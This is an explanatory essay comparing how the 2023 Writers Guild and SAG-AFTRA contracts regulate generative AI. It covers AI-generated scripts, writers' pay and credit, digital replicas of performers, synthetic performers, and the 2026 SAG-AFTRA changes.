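# How the 2023 AI terms of SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild compare

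## Why did both unions bargain over AI, and what did the writers get?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents the writers of American films and scripted television, and SAG-AFTRA represents the performers. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios and streaming services. In 2023 both went on strike against its members, and each strike ended in a contract that regulated artificial intelligence.

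The writers struck first, from 2 May to 26 September 2023 according to Law Insider's *Strike Termination Agreement of 2023* (2023). The WGA (2023) counted 148 days. The performers struck from July to November, so the two strikes overlapped for part of the summer. The writers' new terms took effect on 25 September 2023 and ran to 1 May 2026. SAG-AFTRA's first pay rises began on 9 November 2023, and its contract ran to 30 June 2026.

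The WGA's contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets the lowest fee a company may pay for each kind of writing. It also sets rules on screen credit and on residuals, the payments writers earn when a film or programme is shown again or released in another market. Individual writers may negotiate better terms but cannot accept worse ones. SAG-AFTRA's TV/Theatrical contract sets minimum terms for performers in the same way.

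The two contracts define generative AI (GAI) in nearly the same way. The memorandum of agreement between the AMPTP and the WGA (2023) defines it as AI that "learns patterns from data and produces content" based on those patterns, and lists ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E as examples. The term does not cover "traditional AI", such as software used for visual effects.

Performers sought AI terms because they worried that studios would copy their faces and voices or replace them with computer-generated characters, while writers worried about their fees, credit and ultimately their jobs.

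### What the guild asked for

The screenwriter John August (2023), a member of the guild's negotiating committee, wrote in *My history with AI* that the guild wanted AI output to count as neither "literary material" nor "source material", two terms the MBA defines precisely. Another text from the talks, on August's website, explains that employers might otherwise use AI to lower writers' pay, take away their credit or, in the extreme case, stop hiring them.

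The guild put its first AI proposal to the AMPTP on 20 March 2023. Geisinger (2023) reported in *Writers Guild of America proposal to allow AI in script writing* that it surprised people who had expected a demand for a ban. The WGA explained in a Twitter thread that the proposal would bar AI from writing or rewriting work under the MBA, and bar companies from assigning AI text to a writer to adapt. A studio could still refer a writer to AI output as research, as it might to a Wikipedia article. The WGA's (2023) list of demands from 1 May, the day before the strike, also included a ban on training AI with scripts written under the MBA. The AMPTP rejected the AI proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

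By August the companies had conceded a lot. Their 11 August offer, published eleven days later (AMPTP, 2023), already included most of the rules on pay, credit and disclosure that became the core of the final text. It also accepted that no company could make a writer use GAI to write. The published offer has no rules on a writer's voluntary use of AI and no clause against evasion, but the September contract has both.

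The guild did not win one of its March demands, a ban on companies assigning AI text to writers. The contract allows the practice but regulates what companies must then pay, credit and disclose. Most of the detail in the AI terms, and most of the potential for dispute, follows from that concession.

### Who counts as a writer

The AI terms form a new Article 72 of the MBA. Paragraphs A to E govern scripts, F reserves the parties' rights over AI training, and G provides for meetings between the guild and the companies.

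Under paragraph B, neither GAI nor traditional AI is a person, so neither is a "writer" or a "professional writer", and nothing that either produces is literary material. Those terms come from the 2020 MBA, which stayed in force wherever the 2023 memorandum did not amend it. The MBA defines literary material by a long list that includes stories, outlines, treatments, dialogue and finished screenplays. A writer is a person whom a company employs to produce such material. A professional writer is a person who sells a company unpublished, unproduced work and has a track record, such as thirteen weeks of employment or one screen credit.

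How much did paragraph B add? Two days into the strike the AMPTP (2023) pointed out that the existing contract already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material from being a writer, and concluded that AI text could not earn a writing credit. The 2020 text bears this out. Paragraph B removed a possible dispute, and did so for earlier contracts as well, but it gave writers little they could not already have argued for. (Whether a studio may film a script that no human wrote is a separate matter.)

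Taken alone, the rule that AI text is not literary material could even have hurt writers. When a company gives a guild writer a script from outside the MBA, the ordinary rules treat that script as an earlier work, which reduces the writer's fee, credit and later rights. The AMPTP pointed to this in August, when it said its AI offer gave writers more protection than they had if a studio handed them a script by a British writer working outside the MBA. By the same reasoning, AI text that was not literary material would have been treated like the British script, and Paragraph C exists to prevent that.

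### When a company hands a writer AI text

Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer GAI-produced text that has not been published or exploited and instructs the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose where the text came from, and the text is excluded from three calculations.

The writers' first gain was protection for their pay. "Assigned material" is what a company gives a writer to work from. Under the 2020 MBA, a writer hired to write a screenplay at the minimum rate earns an additional sum unless the company in good faith supplies a novel, play, treatment or story as its basis. A writer who receives a full screenplay and changes it earns only the much lower rewrite fee. AI text does not count as assigned material, so a company cannot use it to avoid the additional sum or to pay only the rewrite fee.

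AI text does not count as "source material", a category that affects which credit a screenwriter can receive. For films, source material means everything a screenplay draws on other than a story written for it. When a script has source material, a screenwriter who invents the plot cannot normally receive a "Story by" credit. The best credit available is "Screen Story by", and only if the story is substantially new or different from the source. Credit also affects pay, because credited writers receive the residual for showing a cinema film on television or by streaming, which the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* lists as 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts.

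Separated rights are a bundle of rights that the writer of an original story keeps after the company buys the script. The WGA's guide lists the right to publish the script or a book derived from it, the right to stage it after a waiting period, and payments for sequels. The writer of an original script also gets the first chance to rewrite it. If the company has not produced the film within five years, the writer then has two years to buy the material back, provided the project is not in active development. A writer who starts from someone else's story, acquired outside the guild's jurisdiction, generally loses these rights unless the new story is no longer substantially similar to the old one. Under paragraph C, AI text cannot be grounds for denying a writer these rights. To qualify, the writer must still write an original story and receive a story credit on the finished film.

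### The contract's example in dollars

The parties included an example in the article. A company gives Writer A what is essentially a complete screenplay generated by GAI, supplies nothing else, and tells Writer A to rewrite it. The company must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus the additional sum for a screenplay with no assigned material.

In the contract's first period, the screenplay minimum for a film costing $5 million or more was $95,951 and the additional sum was $21,328, so Writer A's minimum was $117,279. If the AI script had counted as an existing screenplay, the company could have offered the rewrite minimum of $42,653, which is $74,626 less. Writer A's minimum was about 2.7 times the rewrite minimum, and on films costing less than $5 million it is roughly double.

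| Film budget and period | Writer A's minimum | Rewrite minimum alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million or more, to 1 May 2024 | $117,279 | $42,653 | $74,626 |
| $5 million or more, 2 May 2024 to 1 May 2025 | $121,383 | $44,146 | $77,237 |
| $5 million or more, 2 May 2025 to 1 May 2026 | $125,023 | $45,470 | $79,553 |
| Under $5 million, to 1 May 2024 | $57,289 | $27,978 | $29,311 |

The $117,279 is also the schedule's minimum for an original screenplay without a treatment (a prose version of the story that often comes before the script). So at the minimum rate, the company pays Writer A as much for reworking the AI draft as it would for a script written from nothing. Article 72 doesn't guarantee equal pay above the minimum. If a writer usually earns several times that rate, the company could still argue for a lower fee because half the work is already done.

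In the example, the company then hires Writer B to rewrite Writer A's version. Writer B earns the ordinary rewrite minimum, $42,653 in the first period, because a human screenplay now exists. The guild must also count Writer A's script when it determines Writer B's credit and eligibility for separated rights. The two writers' minimums total $159,932. If the AI script had counted as the first draft, both jobs would have been rewrites and cost a total of $85,306.

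The WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says that the writer who receives an AI screenplay is its first writer. That writer may also be entitled to a paid rewrite, which the 2023 contract guarantees to anyone a company hires for a first-draft screenplay at 200% of the minimum or less. However, the example does not mention this guarantee, and the parties left open whether Writer A can claim it. The example also does not cover a company that asks only for a "polish", the MBA's term for changes to dialogue, narration or action that leave the plot alone, for which the minimum was $21,328. The rule on assigned material should defeat that tactic too, but a writer would have to argue from the general wording.

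In a second example, for television, the AI text is a story and Writer A writes the teleplay. The company must pay for story and teleplay together. For an hour of network prime time in the first period, that was $43,862, compared with $28,858 for a teleplay alone.

### Published text and the duty to disclose

All of paragraph C depends on the words "previously published or exploited". This limit matches the rest of the MBA, which has never covered the purchase of work already published or exploited in any medium. A published novel is source material whoever wrote it, and the limit keeps that rule for a novel written by GAI.

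A company could also exploit this by generating a story, publishing it as a cheap e-book, and then hiring a writer to adapt it. Paragraph C would no longer apply. The writer would lose the additional $21,328 (on the first-period figures for a larger film) and would have to show that the screenplay told a substantially new story before claiming separated rights. If the company published an AI-generated screenplay instead, it could try to pay only the rewrite fee.

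The parties anticipated this, and each company promises not to release or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading" the provision. But a company's purpose is hard to prove from outside. A company that released its AI e-book to make money from it, and only later thought of a film, would have a credible defence. The promise also binds only the companies that signed. If an unconnected publisher issues an AI novel and a studio buys the film rights, nothing in the promise appears to stop the studio from treating the book as source material. I think this is the weakest point in the writers' terms, at least on paper.

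The disclosure duty has the same limits, although the guild has described it more broadly. In its summary of the contract, the WGA told members that a company must disclose if "any materials" it gives them come from AI or "incorporate AI-generated material". The contract requires disclosure only if the material is written, unpublished and produced by GAI, and the company instructs the writer to use it as the basis for the script. A mood board of AI images is therefore not covered. The contract also does not mention material that merely incorporates AI output.

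Suppose an executive drafts an outline, has ChatGPT fill in the second act, and sends it to a writer as background reading. According to the guild's summary, the executive must disclose the AI passages, but under the contract the executive could argue that a person produced the outline and nobody told the writer to build on it. The guild notes that the contract prevails wherever the two differ, yet the summary's broader wording was still on the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* page in November 2026. Companies may well follow that wording in practice, but a writer who needed to enforce it would have to start from the contract's narrower text.

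### When the writer uses AI

Under paragraph D, a writer who wants to use GAI must first get the company's consent and must follow its policies on such matters as privacy, security and copyright. The company may refuse, including when the use could damage the copyright in the work. The AMPTP had raised the copyright problem at the start of the strike, in its statement of 4 May. It said that writers wanted to use the technology without any change to how credits are determined, and that this was complicated because AI material cannot be copyrighted.

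Writers largely got what the AMPTP described. If the company consents, a script that a writer prepares with GAI, or that includes GAI-generated passages, counts as literary material, and the protections of paragraph C apply. The writer keeps the full fee and remains eligible for credit and separated rights. These assurances depend on consent, so the contract does not extend them to a writer who secretly uses ChatGPT. That writer has broken paragraph D and may also face the argument that some of the pages are not literary material.

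Under paragraph E, a company may not require a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a GAI program to produce what would otherwise be literary material. It may require a writer to use programs that don't generate this kind of text, such as one that checks a script for plagiarism.

The two paragraphs let the company refuse a writer's use of AI and let the writer refuse to write with it, but they do not let the writer stop the company from using AI itself. Paragraph E concerns the tools a writer must use. In the contract's example, the company has already run a GAI program, and Writer A rewrites the output without using the program. A writer who objects to such work can turn down the assignment, but Article 72 provides no right to accept it and insist on starting afresh.

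## What may a studio do with a digital copy of a performer?

Article 72 regulates text, which a studio can get from any writer or from a machine. A performer brings a particular face and voice, and by 2023 studios could copy both. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) with the AMPTP allows producers to make and use a "digital replica", a digital copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness, if the performer agrees and, in most cases, if the producer pays. (Separate rules apply to "synthetic performers", AI-generated figures who resemble nobody in particular.)

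SAG-AFTRA members ratified a successor contract in a vote that ended on 4 June 2026, according to the *Summer 2026* (2026) issue of the union's magazine. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030 and tightens many of the 2023 rules. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes.

### Which copies the rules cover

An "employment-based digital replica" is a copy of a principal performer (someone with a role, not an extra) who has a job on the production. Under the 2023 definition, the producer makes it digitally, with the performer's physical participation, to show the performer in footage or sound that he or she did not perform. A "background actor digital replica" is the equivalent for an extra. An "independently created digital replica" is a recognisable copy of a performer who has no job on the production in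 the role the copy plays. The copy must play a character, so a digital Marilyn Monroe appearing as herself falls outside the definition.

The words "physical participation" left a gap for copies made from a film's own footage. If a studio filmed an actor for two days and then built a copy from the footage without scanning the actor, the copy was arguably not employment-based, because the actor took no part in making it. It was not independently created either, because the actor was hired for the role. The union could have replied that acting for the camera was participation enough, but it no longer needs that argument, because the 2026 contract counts a replica that a producer makes from the film's own footage as employment-based, for principals and extras alike.

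It is less clear which rules apply to older scans. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* told performers whom studios had already scanned that the new terms would apply to "any use going forward". The contract's wording is narrower. Its rules on employment-based replicas apply to copies made under those rules, for performers whose own contracts date from at least 90 days after ratification. If a studio puts an older scan into a new film without hiring the performer, the copy more plausibly counts as independently created. The performer could still refuse that use, but had no guaranteed minimum fee until 2026.

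The rules on use do not cover some familiar effects. A producer owes no replica fee for a digital figure that does something too dangerous for a person, or that the audience cannot recognise, such as a masked character. The rules for background actors also exclude "tiling", in which a crew films the same group of extras in several positions and joins the shots into a larger crowd.

### Notice and consent for a scan

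A producer who wants to scan a performer must give 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if that comes later. The producer also needs the performer's consent. The consent wording must be "clear and conspicuous", and the performer must sign or initial it separately, even if it is part of the employment contract. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* gives bold capitals as an example of wording that stands out. The same rules apply to extras, who may sign on the voucher that records their day's work.

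The union says producers previously surprised performers with scans on set and hid permission in the fine print. It also concedes that a producer may still refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan.

Scanning on a working day counts as work time. For a scan on a separate day, a principal performer earns a day's pay at their usual rate, and at least the day-performer minimum, unless the producer is already paying them for that day. If the producer chose the date to suit the performer, the performer earns half a day's pay for a session of up to four hours. An extra who comes in only for a scan earns a full day's pay.

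Since 2026 a producer has also needed an "articulable business reason" for requesting a scan, but does not have to volunteer it. The new contract also bars producers from using fingerprints, palmprints and iris scans for purposes unrelated to the film, except to run security systems such as door locks.

### Consent to a particular use

Even after a performer consents to a scan, the producer generally needs a further consent that contains a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" before using the replica in new footage or having it speak new lines.

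The contract gives no example of a "reasonably specific description" of how a replica will be used. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* found much of the language in the union's summary vague, and Aaron-Stelluto, a lawyer interviewed for the article, singled out this phrase. SAG-AFTRA replied that legal precedent would lead an arbitrator to require a specific description. A form that described the replica crossing a bridge in scene 42, without dialogue, would surely be specific enough, and one that covered "additional scenes as required" probably would not. Disputes are likely over descriptions between those extremes, and the talent agents' list of 2026 changes includes no new definition.

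A studio can use the employment contract to get the performer's consent to using the copy in the film they are working on. For any other film, or for another medium such as a video game, the studio must ask later and bargain separately with the performer over the use. A studio therefore can't make a permanent, all-purpose licence a condition of someone's first job.

Planned groups of films, such as a trilogy, are an exception. A principal performer may agree at the outset to the use of a replica in the later films if the producer identifies each film and describes each use. That consent is valid only if the performer is also employed on the later film or has died before its production begins. The exception doesn't cover extras, so a producer must always ask for their consent later.

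Consent survives the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the producer has no valid consent for a dead performer, it must ask whoever legally controls the performer's rights, usually the estate, or the union if it cannot find that representative. SAG-AFTRA says it took this arrangement from the existing rules on reusing clips. The union argues that performers gain from the arrangement because state laws, even California's, give the dead little protection against use in films.

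Under the trilogy exception, if an actor signs for three films and dies after the first, the studio can use a replica in the other two based on the consent the actor signed when first hired. The description of the use still limits what the studio may do, but an actor who objects to posthumous appearances needs to write that into the consent.

### What a replica earns

When a replica does work that the performer would otherwise have done in person on the same film, the producer pays the performer for the days the work would have taken. The rate is the performer's own daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher.

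The day-performer minimum was $1,246 in the last year of the 2023 contract, according to SAG-AFTRA (2026). A film performer hired for one day at that rate, whose replica did the equivalent of four more days' work, would earn $1,246 for the day in person and $4,984 for the replica's work, a total of $6,230. In November 2023, before two annual rises, the minimum was about $1,158 and the total would have been about $5,790.

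| Arrangement at 2025–26 minimums | Pay |
|---|---|
| Five days in person at the day rate | $6,230 |
| One day in person, replica's work estimated at four days | $6,230 |
| One day in person, same work estimated at two days | $3,738 |
| One week in person at the weekly rate | $4,326 |

The replica costs as much as five separate days of acting, and $1,904 more than hiring the performer for a week. At minimum rates, a studio saves nothing on wages by replacing filmed days one for one. It can still save money because pay for a replica doesn't account for overtime, meal breaks or idle days. For example, a performer who films on Monday and Friday may be owed pay for the days in between. If a replica plays Friday's scene, the studio owes only one extra day's pay.

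The producer also estimates how many days the work would have taken. The estimate must be in good faith and use "objective criteria", but the performer will have trouble checking it because the scenes were never shot in the ordinary way. If the producer estimates two days when four would be accurate, the performer loses $2,492.

A studio owes no extra pay for a replica's work if the performer's existing fee would have covered that work. The contract's example is a "major role" guest performer on an hour-long television drama who works three days and whose replica does the equivalent of three more. The guest's fee already covers the longer period. The studio also owes nothing extra when the replica only alters a scene that the performer acted in person, for instance by moving an actor from the front seat of a car to the back. Performers on "Schedule F" contracts, who receive a large flat fee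 for a film, get extra pay only if they have negotiated it.

Replica work counts towards residuals as if the performer had done it in person. Where the contract divides residuals among the cast by time worked and salary, the four replica days in the example increase the performer's share.

Producers do not have to pay an extra a separate fee for using the extra's replica in crowd work in the same film. Instead, they may not use replicas to fill the background places that the union contract covers in a scene, or use an extra's replica to avoid hiring that extra. SAG-AFTRA reads the second restriction to mean that a producer who would have hired an extra for a week cannot hire the person for one day and use the replica for the rest. Once the covered places are full, however, the contract gives extras no claim to additional places filled by a digital crowd.

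If an extra's replica plays a principal role, the extra receives the day-performer minimum for each estimated day, plus residuals. That minimum was $1,246 a day in 2025–26, compared with $224 for ordinary background work. An extra also receives the day-performer rate if the producer alters the extra's lips or face to add spoken dialogue.

If a studio uses a principal performer's digital copy in another film, the fee is negotiable but can't be less than the day-performer rate, and the performer also receives any residuals that apply. For an extra, the minimum is the background day rate. If the other production is under a different SAG-AFTRA contract, that contract sets the minimum.

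### Copying someone who is not in the film

The 2023 rules on independently created replicas were much less generous. The producer needed signed consent with a reasonably specific description, and had to bargain with the performer. But the contract set no minimum fee and required no residuals, only pension and health contributions on whatever the producer paid.

The 2023 rules made a performer's guaranteed pay depend too much on how the studio made the copy. Most performers were entitled to at least the day rate and residuals if a studio reused a scan from an earlier job, but only to the right to refuse and to bargain if it built an equally good copy from old films. The 2026 contract largely removes this difference. The day-performer rate, $1,283 from July 2026, is now also the minimum for an independently created replica, and residuals are due whenever a human performer would have earned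 them for the same performance. Stars would be paid far more than the minimum anyway, so the change matters most to less famous performers.

Consent for these replicas also has a later deadline. The producer must get it before "exploitation", whereas consent to reuse a scan must come before use. On its face, the wording lets a studio build the copy and edit it into a film before asking the performer to sign. A performer who refused at that stage would have considerable bargaining power, but the copy would already exist.

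The producer needs no consent if the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, would protect the use. The contract's examples include satire, parody, criticism, docudrama and biographical or historical work. The exception depends on what the Constitution protects, so a use should not qualify merely because the film is historical. But a studio might still argue that it may cast a replica of a living actor as Abraham Lincoln in a historical film, and the performer might have to contest an unsettled constitutional question to enforce a contractual right. The exception doesn't apply to employment-based replicas, and the talent agents' list of 2026 changes includes no change to it.

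### Changes that need no permission

The contract also regulates "digital alteration", meaning changes to an already recorded performance. The producer again needs the performer's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the change, unless the footage or sound remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The same exception applies to new scenes made with an employment-based or background replica.

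In the 2023 contract, that phrase did not identify which script counted. A producer could rewrite a scene after filming, use a replica to deliver the new lines, and argue that the result was still "as scripted". Under the 2026 contract, only a script that the performer had received by the last day of performing the scene counts, which excludes later rewrites. Neither contract appears to settle how far a scene may depart from the script before it stops being "substantially" the same.

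A second list of exceptions covers routine post-production: cosmetics, wardrobe, timing, pitch, noise reduction, visual effects and changes to obtain a wider age rating. Most of these are uncontroversial, but the list also includes "an adjustment in dialogue or narration", which could mean correcting one word or replacing a sentence. A producer may also change dialogue for a particular market, for example by removing references to a plane crash from the airline version.

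Dubbing was the largest of these exceptions. In 2023 a producer could alter a performer's voice and lip movements to fit a foreign language without the performer's consent. SAG-AFTRA explained that its contracts already permitted dubbing. But older dubbing used another actor's voice, while a replica can make the original performer appear to speak fluent Korean. The 2026 contract requires consent to dub with a replica, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. A film that begins shooting in June 2027 falls under the old rule even if the studio dubs it years later.

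### Who keeps the copy, and what happens in a strike

The employer owns a replica it makes during production, just as it owns the footage. SAG-AFTRA describes the performer's right to consent as a negotiated exception to the employer's copyright.

The 2023 contract had no specific rule on storing digital copies, and the union referred members to state privacy laws. The 2026 contract requires producers to restrict access to people with a legitimate business need and to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use or copying.

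SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* took the position that anyone who bought a replica also took on the obligations attached to it, although the union had warned in its FAQs that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. Now the original producer remains responsible after a sale unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the replica rules, including arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably withhold approval.

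A performer who consents to a replica may later go on strike. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged after the 2023 deal that a producer could still use the replica during the strike, to the extent the performer had already consented. The 2026 contract bars such use where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* described this as a ban on replacing striking performers with their replicas. Routine alterations that don't require consent can apparently continue.

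### A rule for every writer, a licence for each performer

The performers' rules focus on informed consent and compensation, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. A performer decides whether to license a digital copy for each use, and can negotiate a price above the minimum. By contrast, Article 72 gives every writer who receives an AI draft, famous or new, the same protection without negotiation.

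Much of this difference follows from what each union protects. An AI-generated screenplay usually imitates no identifiable writer, so the studio has no obvious person to ask for permission. The threat is to whoever gets the next assignment, and a rule about assignments addresses it. A replica copies one person, and performers can reasonably differ about what they would let their copy do. One may welcome a younger digital self in a flashback, while another may find it repellent. When members asked why their contract lacked the writers' statement that AI is not a person, SAG-AFTRA answered that the unions' terms reflect differences in the work.

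The difference between text and likeness does not fully explain the contrast between the two agreements. Writers can have recognisable styles, and the WGA could have sought a right to refuse scripts generated in imitation of a named writer, but Article 72 contains no such right. SAG-AFTRA did adopt rules that apply to all performers where individual consent would have been weak protection. The clearest example is its ban on using replicas to fill the covered background places, since an extra earning $224 a day has little power to negotiate alone.

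Under the 2026 contract, performers still license their own replicas, but the union sets more of the terms. A producer may not use a minor's replica to show nudity or simulated sex. A performer's earlier signed consent no longer permits the use of a replica during a strike where the new ban applies. The union also has a say in who may take over responsibility for a replica.

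## Can a studio do without writers or performers altogether?

The replica rules cover real performers, whose permission the studio must ask and whom it must usually pay. But generative AI can also produce a convincing human figure that isn't based on any particular person, or a script that no writer worked on. Neither 2023 contract forbids a studio from using these. The performers' contract requires the studio to notify the union and bargain over such a figure, while the writers' contract has no similar requirement for such a script.

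### A performer who is nobody

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum sets four conditions for a "synthetic performer", and a figure must meet all of them:

1. Its makers intend it to give the clear impression of a real performer, and it does, but nobody could recognise it as any actual one.
2. No human being provides its voice.
3. It is not a digital replica.
4. The production has not hired a human performer for the role.

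The contract separately exempts non-human characters, which studios have long created without actors.

The condition about the voice leaves a considerable gap. SAG-AFTRA's member bulletin *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) confirms that a character voiced by a live performer is not a synthetic performer. A studio could therefore generate a character's face and body and hire an actor for one day to record the dialogue, without having to notify the union under this clause. At the 2025–26 minimum day rate, the recording would cost $1,246, compared with $12,460 for ten days of acting on set. The 2026 definition has the same condition, according to the Association of Talent Agents' summary.

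If a synthetic performer takes a human role that would otherwise have gone to someone under the union contract, the producer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any". The bulletin points out that "consideration" is a legal term broader than pay, so the union could ask for something else, such as a commitment to hire people for other roles. But "if any" allows the producer to argue that it owes nothing.

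The 2023 clause sets no minimum payment, no deadline for the notice, and no rule for what happens if the talks fail. Bargaining in good faith means negotiating seriously, but neither side has to agree. The union's bulletin includes a question about who will get paid "if the union grants consent", although the contract gives the union no power to refuse. If a producer ignores the clause, an arbitrator can award money but cannot stop the film. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) called synthetic performers "a key area not addressed" beyond notice and bargaining.

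### When the figure has a real actor's eyes

A synthetic performer who is unrecognisable as a whole may still have a real performer's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears. If a producer deliberately creates such a figure, it may need the real performer's consent and must then bargain with them over the use. The rule applies only if the producer obtained the likeness by naming both the performer and the feature in the prompt, the instruction given to the AI system. If the producer did this for one actor's eyes and another's mouth, it needs consent from both. The First Amendment exception for replicas also applies here.

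The rule probably depends on the prompt because the prompt can serve as proof, though the contract does not give a reason. Many people have similar noses, and an AI model trained on thousands of faces will produce resemblances that nobody asked for. A prompt that names an actor and the actor's nose identifies the person and shows that the resemblance was intentional.

However, a producer can get the same nose by uploading a photograph without a name, or by describing the feature in enough detail for the system to reproduce it. Neither method would meet the contract's test. The producer also controls the evidence, because the clause does not require it to keep its prompts or show them to anyone.

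Once this rule applies, the producer has no further duty to bargain with the union or to pay for using the synthetic performer. Suppose a studio pays a star to use her eyes on a generated character who replaces a supporting actor. The star has consented and negotiated a fee, for which the clause sets no minimum. The supporting actor gets nothing, and the union loses the chance to bargain over the lost job.

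### Tilly Norwood and the proposed tax

In 2025 an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood made the synthetic performer clause a public issue. Sobhanian's *Support Artists Not Algorithms* dates her debut to a short video in July and notes that she had by then appeared only on social media. It also repeats a description of her as having "the Margot Robbie smile". Under the 2023 clause, that resemblance alone would not require a producer to seek Robbie's consent.

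Norwood's creator, the Dutch actress and producer Eline Van der Velden, then suggested at a summit in Zurich that an agency might soon sign the character, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood*. On 30 September SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was not an actor but a computer-generated character, trained on performers' work without permission or payment. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) quotes Van der Velden describing the character as "experimentation, not substitution".

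The union also reminded producers that they had to notify it and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Its statement circulated in two versions. The one TheWrap quotes applies this duty whenever a producer uses a synthetic performer. The one in Comics Beat's *SAG-AFTRA firmly states AI can't replace human performers* adds the word "generally", which is more accurate because the duty arises only when the synthetic performer takes a human role that a union performer would have filled.

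Norwood appeared only on social media, so the clause hardly applied. If a studio bound by the contract had cast her in a human role with a generated voice, the union would have been entitled to notice and negotiations. The studio could then have gone ahead even if the two sides had not reached an agreement.

SAG-AFTRA entered the 2026 negotiations wanting to make synthetic performers more expensive to use. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, described the "Tilly tax" as a fee meant to make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the expected proposal would have a studio pay into a union compensation fund whatever a member would have earned in the role. This would have removed the saving on wages, but a studio might still have saved on travel, costumes and scheduling.

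Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not consider the tax because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long resisted contract terms for technology without an established pattern of use, and this reluctance contributed to the impasse over AI in 2023. It does not fully explain why they refused a fixed price in 2026, since they had agreed to a clause on synthetic performers in 2023, when the use of such performers was at least as hypothetical.

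### What counts as "significant additional value"?

Instead of the tax, the producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They declared that they do not intend to use a "Synthetic" (the new term for a synthetic performer) in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They also committed to a strict schedule for notice and bargaining.

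The contract does not define "significant additional value," according to insiders who spoke to TheWrap. A studio might argue that a cheaper synthetic actor adds value to the film by freeing money for better sets. The union could answer that budget savings don't count as value to the film, because otherwise every synthetic actor would qualify. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said producers usually justify synthetic actors by citing action that is too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, or a character that is itself artificial.

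The producer must also show that a synthetic actor adds significant value over what a digital replica of a real performer could do, because replica work may count as human performance under this test. If a studio wants a synthetic actor for a fall from a burning building, the union can ask why it doesn't use a replica of a union member. Crabtree-Ireland argued that synthetics and replicas differ little in technical capability, and that the comparison therefore narrows the use of synthetics considerably. This requirement is probably the strongest part of the new clause, since danger alone no longer justifies a synthetic actor. The union may find it harder to object when the character is supposed to be artificial.

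The wording is also weaker because a declaration that producers "do not intend" to do something is less than a promise not to do it. TheWrap reported that the declaration is part of a memorandum of understanding. Still, the talent agents' summary lists it among the commitments whose violation the union can take to arbitration, so a producer could not safely treat it as only a statement of current plans.

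In such an arbitration, the union may seek damages that are not necessarily limited to what a human performer would have earned. For a three-day role at the minimum rate from July 2026, those earnings would be $3,849, which a studio might be willing to pay. The new wording allows a larger award but does not guarantee one or set an amount. According to the summary, the union may seek damages for a violation, but not for a failure to agree. A producer who follows the schedule and convinces the arbitrator that the synthetic adds enough value may therefore owe nothing beyond what it agrees to pay.

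Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, which could deter a production that has already booked its stages and crew. RedShark News (2026) reported that union leaders predicted the test would confine synthetics to a few edge cases. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the clause lets both sides work through real uses as they arise and could lead to more concrete terms in the next contract. Her description seems fair, since the parties have yet to define the clause's central phrase.

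### A script with no writer

Article 72 does not expressly ban a studio from generating a screenplay with AI and filming it without hiring a writer. Press summaries of the writers' deal often said that AI "can't write" scripts, and the guild's own summary said that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". These statements are correct only in the narrow sense that the WGA's 2023 memorandum does not count AI output as literary material.

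Other parts of the article suggest that this was deliberate. Under Paragraph E, a company "may not require" a writer to write with GAI, so the parties knew how to draft a prohibition. The final text also omits the bar on AI writing that the guild proposed in March 2023. Paragraph G entitles the guild to request meetings at least twice a year about how the companies use and intend to use GAI in developing and producing films. Such meetings would have less purpose if the contract already ruled out AI scripts.

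If a studio filmed an AI-written script without hiring a writer, the Writers Guild could still object. The companies promised not to "publish or exploit" AI text to evade the protections for writers' pay, credit and rights, and filming a script is a way of exploiting it. The studio would reply that those protections apply only when it gives AI text to a writer, so it isn't evading them if it hires no writer. On the wording alone, the studio's reading looks stronger.

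The guild would have a better case if a person had shaped the script. Most usable screenplays will probably take more than one prompt, with someone choosing between versions, cutting scenes and rewriting dialogue. If the company employed someone to do that work, the guild could argue that this person was a writer under the MBA, whatever the job title, and was owed at least the minimum fee. The guild also kept its right under US labour law to request information it needs to enforce Article 72, and that right could help it find out who did the work.

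A studio that hires a guild writer to rework an AI screenplay owes at least the full screenplay minimum, but if it films the AI screenplay unchanged, it owes no writer anything. Article 72 therefore removes much of the saving from using AI to reduce a writer's work, but still leaves studios a financial incentive to eliminate the job.

Copyright gives studios a reason for caution. If AI material cannot be copyrighted, as the AMPTP said during the strike, a rival might be free to reuse the plot and dialogue of an AI-written film, though not the filmed scenes. That risk could matter much more for a potential franchise than for a cheap film with a short commercial life.

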